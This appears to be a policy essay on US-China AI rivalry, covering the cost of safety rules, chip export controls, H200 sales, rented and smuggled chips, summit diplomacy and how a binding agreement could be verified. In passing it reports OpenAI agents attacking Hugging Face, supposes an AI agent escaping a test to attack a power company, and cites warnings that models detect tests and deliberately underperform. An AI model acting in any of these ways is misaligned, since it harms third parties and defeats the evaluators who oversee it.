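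The United States has influenced Britain's debate more than China has. In 2024 the Labour government promised to put binding requirements on the developers of the most powerful models. In February 2025 The Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill to align with the Trump administration. In November 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a global pact to keep AI under human control, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it. A pact that included China would remove the worry about regulating alone, but negotiating it would take far longer than passing a British law.

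### What safety rules cost

The dispute is partly about how much safety regulation would reduce America's lead over China, which few people try to estimate. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a blog post sympathetic to regulation, estimates that concrete safety proposals would add 1% to 2% to the cost of training a model. If America starts with ten times as much compute as China, a 2% increase in cost would reduce that advantage to about 9.8 times.

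If we also assume that a developer's compute doubles every nine months, losing 2% of it puts the developer about eight days behind. Rules that make a developer wait set it back much further. Anthropic recently voluntarily delayed the start of training on its next model by six weeks, according to VandeHei and Allen. The table compares these delays with a lead of four to six months, which was a reasonable estimate when Kimi K3 appeared.

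| Requirement | Time lost | Share of the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Paperwork and tests that add 1–2% to training costs | 4–8 days | 2–7% |
| Two weeks of testing before release | 14 days | 8–12% |
| A delay like Anthropic's | 6 weeks | 23–35% |
| Amodei's waiting period | 60–90 days | 33–74% |

The last row is close to a worst case for a single model, because it assumes that all work on the next model stops during the wait. Developers could keep using older models and preparing data, so the actual delay would be shorter. But the wait would also apply to later models. With two new models a year, the worst-case delay would total four to six months annually, which is the whole lead. If China never slowed down, even the longer lead that Sacks estimates would be gone in about two years.

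This is why Amodei also wants strict export controls. If an end to distillation widened the gap to nine months, as DeepSeek's researchers feared, the extra time would cover at least one full 90-day wait. But if a company released a new model to the public during the waiting period, a Chinese firm that got around the access limits could use it for AI research before the company itself was allowed to.

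The financial burden of compliance depends mostly on a company's size. Suppose compliance takes 30 people at $500,000 each, or $15 million a year. That is 3% of revenue for a company just above California's threshold and 0.15% for one with revenue of $10 billion. Sacks is right that such costs favour big companies. But they are very small compared with the cost of training a frontier model, so they could hardly decide a race with China.

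Some critics of deregulation deny that regulation slows innovation at all. Abiri argues that good rules often speed it up, and points to emissions standards, which helped create electric car makers such as Tesla and BYD. Much of the research behind this claim concerns environmental rules, and one review Abiri cites found that their effects on competitiveness were generally small. But a car maker has years to adapt to a new standard, while a frontier AI developer can lose its lead in months. The evidence that regulation need not ruin an industry is therefore stronger than the evidence that it would speed up a frontier developer.

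Abiri argues more convincingly that AI capabilities spread too quickly for any lead to last long. If a country gains only a few months by giving up safety rules, the trade looks poor. But this rapid spread also weakens the case for a national safety law, as Moonshot showed by quickly catching up in hacking.

### Does mentioning China change minds?

Studies of lobbying show how companies use the argument but provide little evidence of its effect. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analysed six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, with 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses, most of whom represented the technology industry. Participants described alternatives to the regulation they favoured as anything from infeasible to anti-American. The hearings did not lead to a federal law on frontier AI, but this is weak evidence that the rhetoric worked, because Congress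 has failed to regulate technology companies for many years, often without any mention of China.

American voters don't seem to find competition with China a very persuasive argument against stricter AI rules. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports an April 2026 survey in which Change Research made 2,702 registered voters choose between stricter rules and keeping the American lead. A majority chose stricter rules, and more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it. A survey of 2,299 voters a year earlier had a similar result, although most of those voters also wanted to slow China's progress.

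Other polls broadly agree. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. Three times as many respondents thought China was ahead as thought the United States was, so the warning that America might fall behind will sound out of date to many people. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes another poll, though a coalition of artists campaigning for AI rules paid for it.

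RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that people who were more familiar with AI cared more about American leadership in it, even after adjusting for sex, education and age. Officials and lobbyists who work on AI are presumably more familiar with it than most voters, which might help explain why the argument is so much more popular in Washington than elsewhere.

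A forced-choice question can't show whether mentioning China lowers support for safety rules, because every respondent hears about China. Testing that would take an experiment in which only a random half do. The nearest example is GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, based on a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans in which different groups read different messages about a US-China arms race. Most of the messages hardly changed opinions, but one, a warning about the risks of such a race, led to a 27% drop in agreement that America should invest more in military AI. The questions concerned military spending and cooperation with China, not safety law, and the survey predates ChatGPT by four years.

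*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a more recent experiment, carried out in seven countries in December 2025, in which people compared possible forms of regulation. On average they preferred safety to innovation and international rules to national ones. General support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States. The experiment didn't vary whether people were thinking about Chinese competition, so it doesn't measure the effect of the argument either.

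The missing experiment, which would tell only some voters about China and compare the two groups' support, would be cheap to run. If Change Research had told only half of its 2,702 voters about China, it could have reliably detected a fall in support of about five percentage points. A smaller effect would matter only in a close vote.

### Telling fear from convenience

People may cite China out of real fear, because the argument is useful to them, or both. A company that profits from a claim may still be right, but its motive affects how much weight legislators should give its word, especially about secret capabilities they can't check.

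Private conversations give some evidence of whether people who raise the threat from China are sincere. Axios journalists wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials came back to China, which suggests that those officials were sincere. By contrast, Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up, and one official later concluded that it was a sales pitch.

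A speaker's warnings about China are also more credible if the speaker gives something up because of the same fear. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate on Anthropic's behalf that access to advanced chips was the most important controllable factor in whether China catches up. Anthropic also refuses to serve companies majority-owned by Chinese ones, wherever they are based. This loses it customers, so it is some evidence of sincerity. Its support for chip controls is weaker evidence, because chipmakers lose the sales and the controls hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was also winning the commercial race when Amodei proposed to slow it down.

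Sacks does less well on this test. He opposes safety rules that might shorten America's lead by weeks, yet he has argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to build its own. He can reply that winning means having the world use American technology, which includes chips sold to China. But by that definition, losing a few weeks at the frontier to a safety test matters much less.

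OpenAI changed its position between its March 2025 submission and its November 2026 appeal for shared limits, though Chinese models had not fallen further behind. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, the company may have concluded that the danger was greater than it had thought. Or it may have made the earlier argument partly because it was convenient. OpenAI's private 2025 forecasts of Chinese progress would help decide between these explanations if a court or congressional committee ever obtained them.

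The best way to test whether someone objects only to restraining America alone is probably to offer rules that bind both countries. Someone with only that objection should welcome them, or at least be able to say what proof of Chinese compliance would be enough. In early October Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), although his summit with Xi had just made some progress. He might sincerely believe that Beijing would cheat, but then his objection is about verification, which engineers and diplomats can work on, rather than the burden of American law.

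## Chip controls and talks with Beijing

Foreign governments can try to influence China's choices about AI by restricting the chips that Chinese developers use and by negotiating limits that Beijing would accept. The United States leads on both, but other governments take part. The Dutch government, for example, restricts exports of the machines that make advanced chips.

### How the chip limits work

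On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration announced controls that stopped American designers such as Nvidia and AMD from selling their high-end AI chips to China. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the controls a landmark in US-China relations.

Under those rules, a chip needed a licence if it both calculated quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers versions that calculated about as fast as the originals but had slower connections. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* finds that officials had relied too much on connection speed, which manufacturers could understate or let buyers adjust after the sale. Officials had also underestimated how much a developer could achieve by linking many weaker chips.

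A year later the United States dropped connection speed as a test, according to Access Partnership's *Biden Administration expands semiconductor export restrictions*. The main measure is now total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence for export to China. Nvidia's H200 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and multiplying 990 by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800. It does 8-bit operations twice as fast, which gives the same TPP, so a manufacturer can't get under the limit by choosing a different bit length. Some slower chips also need a licence if they pack a lot of performance into a small area.

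### The H200 sales

After a summit with Xi in 2025, Trump said the United States would let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, although its total processing performance (TPP) is more than three times the limit. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, describes the arrangement. Since January 2026, American officials have considered each application individually, subject to security conditions. The chips travel from the factory in Taiwan through the United States, and the importer pays a 25% tariff. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

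In July a senior Commerce Department official told Congress that exports of H200 chips to China had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Beijing approved deliveries for the first time in August, but required companies to keep most of their chips outside the mainland. Each company's American licence is thought to allow up to 100,000 chips. By November several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each.

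That difference affects how long training takes. At 40% of their top 16-bit speed, 100,000 H200s could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about a month, while 10,000 would take nearly ten months. So for most of the year Beijing's import policy restricted these companies more than Washington's licences did.

Nvidia sold 2.4 billion dollars' worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them without saying why. Reuters also reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval. These figures are hard to reconcile, because at 25,000 to 30,000 dollars a chip, Nvidia's sales would cover only 80,000 to 96,000 chips. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the rest as sales to China, or the estimate of 600,000 is too high. If that estimate is right, the chips in Hong Kong could add nearly a quarter to the industry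 ministry's figure for China's AI computing capacity, assuming the ministry counts 16-bit operations.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed weak chip sales on a "paucity of orders" from China, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But if hundreds of thousands of chips are waiting at the border, Chinese companies probably want them and their government is holding up delivery.

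### Rented and smuggled chips

A Chinese developer can train a model on chips it doesn't own by renting time in a Malaysian data centre and working over the internet from Beijing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls this "a path of least resistance" around the controls, which were written for physical goods. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give the Commerce Department clearer power over remote access, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*.

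Under a rule the department issued in November, a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of TPP to companies based in China, or in certain other countries under American arms embargoes. That equals about 760 H200s. At the same 40% of top speed, 760 chips would take more than ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations, so the threshold leaves room for ordinary business use but not for training a frontier model.

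Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how the rule addresses some obvious workarounds. A company can't avoid the threshold by spreading the work over several data centres that operate as one. The rule also takes into account where the parent company is headquartered, so it treats a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese firm as Chinese. An operator that bought its chips to serve other customers needs a licence before using them for Chinese customers above the threshold.

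The rule has other gaps. It depends on what the supplier knows, so a dishonest customer has a reason to hide behind a front company. It also exempts recommendation systems for shops and social media, and an inspector would need to look closely to tell whether a cluster was being used to recommend videos or train a language model. Data centres that already served Chinese customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence, so it is too early to measure the rule's effect on Chinese developers.

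Smugglers evade the controls by buying chips through a company in a third country and sending them on to China. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) names Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of passing on Nvidia chips. The November rule therefore requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American-owned companies whose suppliers report their shipments. Washington also threatens penalties, including import restrictions, against countries that tolerate evasion.

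### Do the controls work?

Chinese developers provide the best evidence that chip controls slow them down. Moonshot expects slower releases without foreign compute, and Zhipu has already missed a release date, though partly because of the curbs on distillation. These companies have a reason to complain because they want the controls lifted, but they also need to reassure investors, and admitting to delays doesn't help.

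Chinese models have stayed close behind American ones despite the chip controls. They have trailed by about seven months on average since 2023, which covers almost the whole period of the controls. The gap might have closed without the controls, but nobody can observe that.

Evidence that the controls speed up Chinese self-reliance is mixed. In September 2023, only eleven months after the first broad controls, Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made in China, well beyond what American officials had meant to allow. Work on the processor must have started before the 2022 controls, so they can't be the main reason it was developed, though older American restrictions on Huawei may be.

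When America licensed H200 sales to China, Beijing rationed imports to protect demand for Chinese chips. This suggests that America's refusal to sell was not the only reason China wanted its own chips. Years of controls may have convinced Beijing that any American supply is temporary, and Nvidia's sudden halt probably did not change its mind. Selling a few more chips therefore seems unlikely to end China's drive for self-reliance, even if the controls strengthened it.

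### Maximum pressure

McGuire makes the most developed case for tightening chip controls in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations before the May 2026 Beijing summit. He led US-China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council. He argues that Beijing worries much more about falling behind America than about terrorists with dangerous models, and that it uses safety talks to ask for technology. He says the US sent technical experts to the only talks under Biden, while China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls.

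McGuire sees three options for Washington. It could relax the controls and hope that China behaves well, wait for an accident frightening enough to change Beijing's mind, or close every loophole. He prefers the last, which he thinks could extend the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. Beijing would then fear American AI enough to want limits on it, and would keep its promises for fear of detection and retaliation. Talks could continue in the meantime, but only about safety, not chips.

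McGuire's estimate of 18 to 24 months is a judgement, given without a calculation. DeepSeek's researchers thought the gap could reach nine months without distillation. Losing foreign chips as well would presumably widen it, but it would reach 18 months only if the controls worked much better than they have so far.

It is also unclear why a country with a two-year lead would accept limits on itself. McGuire says China would have little leverage in such a negotiation, which is a problem for anyone who wants a treaty that binds both sides. His comparison with the Cold War doesn't settle the question. As he points out, Washington and Moscow signed a hotline agreement and a partial nuclear test ban in 1963, within a year of the Cuban Missile Crisis. America was far ahead in missiles then, but the two countries did not limit the number of missiles until 1972, after the Soviet Union had caught up.

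Chinese scholars argue that pressure makes agreement harder. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from the newsletter AI Safety in China, collects some of their views from the week of the Beijing summit. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University thinks the harder each side seeks safety through a technological lead, the less safe both may become. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University says talk of a race deepens mistrust and gives both sides incentives that conflict with safety. If Beijing believes Washington wants to hold China back, it will see any proposed limit on Chinese models as another chip control. TC260 already lists foreign export controls among the risks to AI safety.

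The diplomatic record doesn't clearly support either side. Xi and Biden reached their understanding on nuclear weapons in November 2024, after two years of tightening controls. Xi and Trump agreed on an incident channel in September 2026, in a year when Washington had relaxed the controls. The new rule on rented chips took effect on 19 November, but Xi still met Trump in Shenzhen that day. So pressure has not stopped China from making agreements that require little of it, and easing the pressure has not yet led to larger concessions.

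Like McGuire, Xiao thinks a sweeping framework is unrealistic and wants narrow work on shared risks, such as technical exchanges on how to evaluate models. McGuire and the Chinese scholars disagree mainly about chips. If the talks exclude chips, as McGuire wants, Washington can't offer the concession Beijing has asked for most often.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

| Date | Meeting | Outcome on AI |
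|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Officials in Geneva | Exchange of views |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi | People, not AI, should decide on nuclear weapons |
| 13–15 May 2026 | Trump and Xi in Beijing | Agreement to set up a government dialogue |
| 20 September 2026 | Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent in New York | AI talks alongside trade talks |
| 23–25 September 2026 | Trump and Xi in Washington | Regular dialogue and a channel for incidents |
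| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi in Shenzhen | The two accounts differ |

AI Safety in China credits the Geneva talks with leading to the nuclear understanding, while McGuire mainly remembers the complaints about chips. Both could be right, since neither country had to give up anything it was known to want when it promised to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons. The governments then held no formal talks on AI risks for two years.

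After the Beijing summit, Bessent said the new talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors and might start within four to eight weeks. China's announcement gave no details. The New York meeting came four months later. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (Zhang, 2026), a report on trade, covers the meeting in one sentence at the end.

The Washington summit produced more, including an agreement to set up an AI dialogue and an incident channel. The White House fact sheet, quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), says both sides agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirms the dialogue and the channel but still calls the technology artificial intelligence. The White House expected the next exchange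 "by November", and Xinhua expected it in November.

### The incident channel

Neither government has said publicly what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Before the summit, American officials proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security.

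A channel could still be useful in the first hours of a crisis. Xiao warns that governments could misread a malfunctioning system as a deliberate attack. If an AI agent escaped from a test in Shanghai and attacked an American power company, for example, Washington might take this for an act of war. A quick explanation from Beijing might prevent retaliation, provided Washington believed it.

But Beijing can only report incidents it knows about, and its filing rules exempt models that developers use only internally. The American government has a similar problem, because California's law requires large developers to report serious incidents to the state, not to Washington. Requiring developers to report incidents to their own national government would therefore make the channel more useful, and each country could do this without the other's consent.

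### What happened in November

In October, officials were discussing AI cooperation as a possible result of the Shenzhen meeting, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). On 10 November, Bessent said the meeting would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

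The leaders met for about an hour on the sidelines of a regional economic summit, according to Ng's (2026) Straits Times report, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. They discussed AI, but neither Bessent's account nor the official Chinese one mentions a separate session of the dialogue, an exchange of testing methods or a joint text. There is no public evidence that a working session took place. Officials may have met quietly, or the two governments may count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange.

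The Chinese account comes from *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, a Xinhua report edited by Xiong (2026).

| Subject | Bessent, 20 November | Xinhua, 19 November |
|---|---|---|
| Military AI | Both leaders agreed that people must be involved in major military decisions | Not mentioned |
| Human control in general | Not mentioned | Xi said AI should always remain under human control |
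| Cooperation | Separate from the competition for AI supremacy | Xi wanted closer coordination on security risks; Trump wanted more cooperation on "super intelligence" |
| Form | An agreement | Statements by each leader |

The military point would be the most important result if both sides confirmed it, because it would extend the understanding on nuclear weapons to ordinary weapons. McGuire had predicted that nuclear weapons were probably the only case in which the two countries would give up the advantages of AI. However, Bessent first said the agreement was that people should be involved in any military decision AI makes, and then that no major operation should begin without a person. Under the second, narrower version, a general could order an attack and leave a swarm of drones to choose every target. China's definition of an unacceptable weapon would also permit that.

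Xinhua's silence does not prove that Xi refused. Chinese readouts often leave out details, and Xi's general phrase about human control could include weapons. But because only one side has described the promise, it commits the other side to very little.

In Shenzhen, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had said in September that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". This position leaves room for a bilateral deal but conflicts with Cai's view that AI governance should include developing countries, and with Beijing's plans for WAICO.

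### What a binding agreement would need

An agreement to restrain developers would need a defined limit, a way to check whether developers were complying, and a response if someone broke the limit. None of the understandings reached so far has all three.

The two governments could agree that no developer may train a model with more than 10^26 operations until it has passed joint safety tests. California's law and China's draft export catalogue already use that number, so officials in both countries know it. The threshold is easy to state but only roughly tracks how dangerous a model is, as GLM-5.3's improvement at hacking showed. An agreement would therefore probably also need a limit on what a model can do.

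**Counting chips.** A 100-day run of 10^26 operations takes about 29,000 H200s, again at 40% of top speed. Inspectors would therefore have to track chips accurately enough to notice that many missing. This is demanding because 29,000 is less than 5% of the stock reported in Hong Kong.

A count of China's advanced chips could start with Nvidia's sales records and American export licences, and it would be easier because one Taiwanese manufacturer makes most of the world's advanced chips. But official records don't include smuggled chips, and Huawei does not publish its output. Tighter controls could make counting harder, because they give buyers a reason to hide chips and China a reason to make its own. Beijing would also want to count the chips in the United States, which has far more.

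**Inspecting data centres.** Those 29,000 chips would use roughly 40 megawatts with their servers and cooling, enough for tens of thousands of homes. Satellites and electricity records could reveal a site of that size, just as the United States and the Soviet Union once used satellites to count each other's missile silos. But a satellite photograph doesn't show whether the computers are training a new model or running an existing one for customers.

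Inspectors would have to enter a data centre to check how a model was trained. They could require the operator to save copies of the model during training, then repeat a short stretch of the run to check that the records were genuine. This would expose trade secrets, and neither country would want the other's inspectors in a military data centre. A developer could also evade inspection by splitting the run among smaller sites, which would slow it somewhat, or by using an undeclared site.

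**Testing models.** Foreign testers can examine a Chinese open-weight model without anyone's permission, as the British did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, but only after its release, when it is too late to withdraw the weights. For a closed model they need the developer's cooperation, and the developer could show them a weaker version or train the model further after the test. TC260 itself warns that some models detect tests and deliberately do badly.

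Chance can also mislead testers. Suppose the limit was a 10% success rate on a simulated attack and a model's true rate was 30%, about what the British measured for Kimi K3.1 Pro on a small network. In ten attempts, the model would succeed at most once about 15% of the time, and would appear to comply. A hundred attempts would almost always reveal the difference. Agreeing on who writes the tests is harder. Cai says China would not accept frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". A good test for biological weapons is also sensitive, because an attacker can learn from the questions what to look for.

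McGuire's conclusion that an agreement would be "impossible to verify" is too strong, and it is hard to reconcile with his own expectation that American AI could detect Chinese cheating after a period of maximum pressure. A combination of methods would catch some violations, since a developer that hid its chips would still have to hide its electricity use and the finished model. These methods are much less likely to catch a small, secret government project.

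If one country breaches the limit, the obvious response is for the other to stop observing it too. This works only if the second country finds out in time. With inspections every six months, a developer could complete a 100-day training run between two visits and be months ahead before anyone objected.

Washington could also make access to chips depend on compliance. Beijing's reluctance to import H200s suggests that offering more of them would be a weak incentive. Access to newer chips in foreign data centres might be a stronger one, because Chinese developers depend on it for frontier training. But rewarding China with chips would also strengthen a US rival, which McGuire wants to avoid.

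Sun Chenghao, another Tsinghua scholar, would build on the nuclear understanding instead, adding detailed procedures and bringing in Britain, France and Russia. Sun thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, and wants the two sides to agree on specific red lines. This would be easier than limiting commercial developers, but it would do little about the severe risks from their models.

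The easiest commercial limit to check may be a rule against publishing a model's weights before it has passed tests for cyber attacks and biological weapons, because any breach would be public. The rule would serve the aim Bessent described in May, and both governments say they worry about terrorists and criminals. Chinese companies publish their best models more often than American companies do, so the rule would restrict China more, and Beijing would probably want something in return. The rule would not cover a dangerous model that a company kept on its own servers.

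Each government would then need the legal power to make its own companies comply with the deal. China could use its proposed export licence for this. The United States has been moving away from such powers. Its November chip rule formally abolished a never-enforced Biden-era export control on certain model weights.
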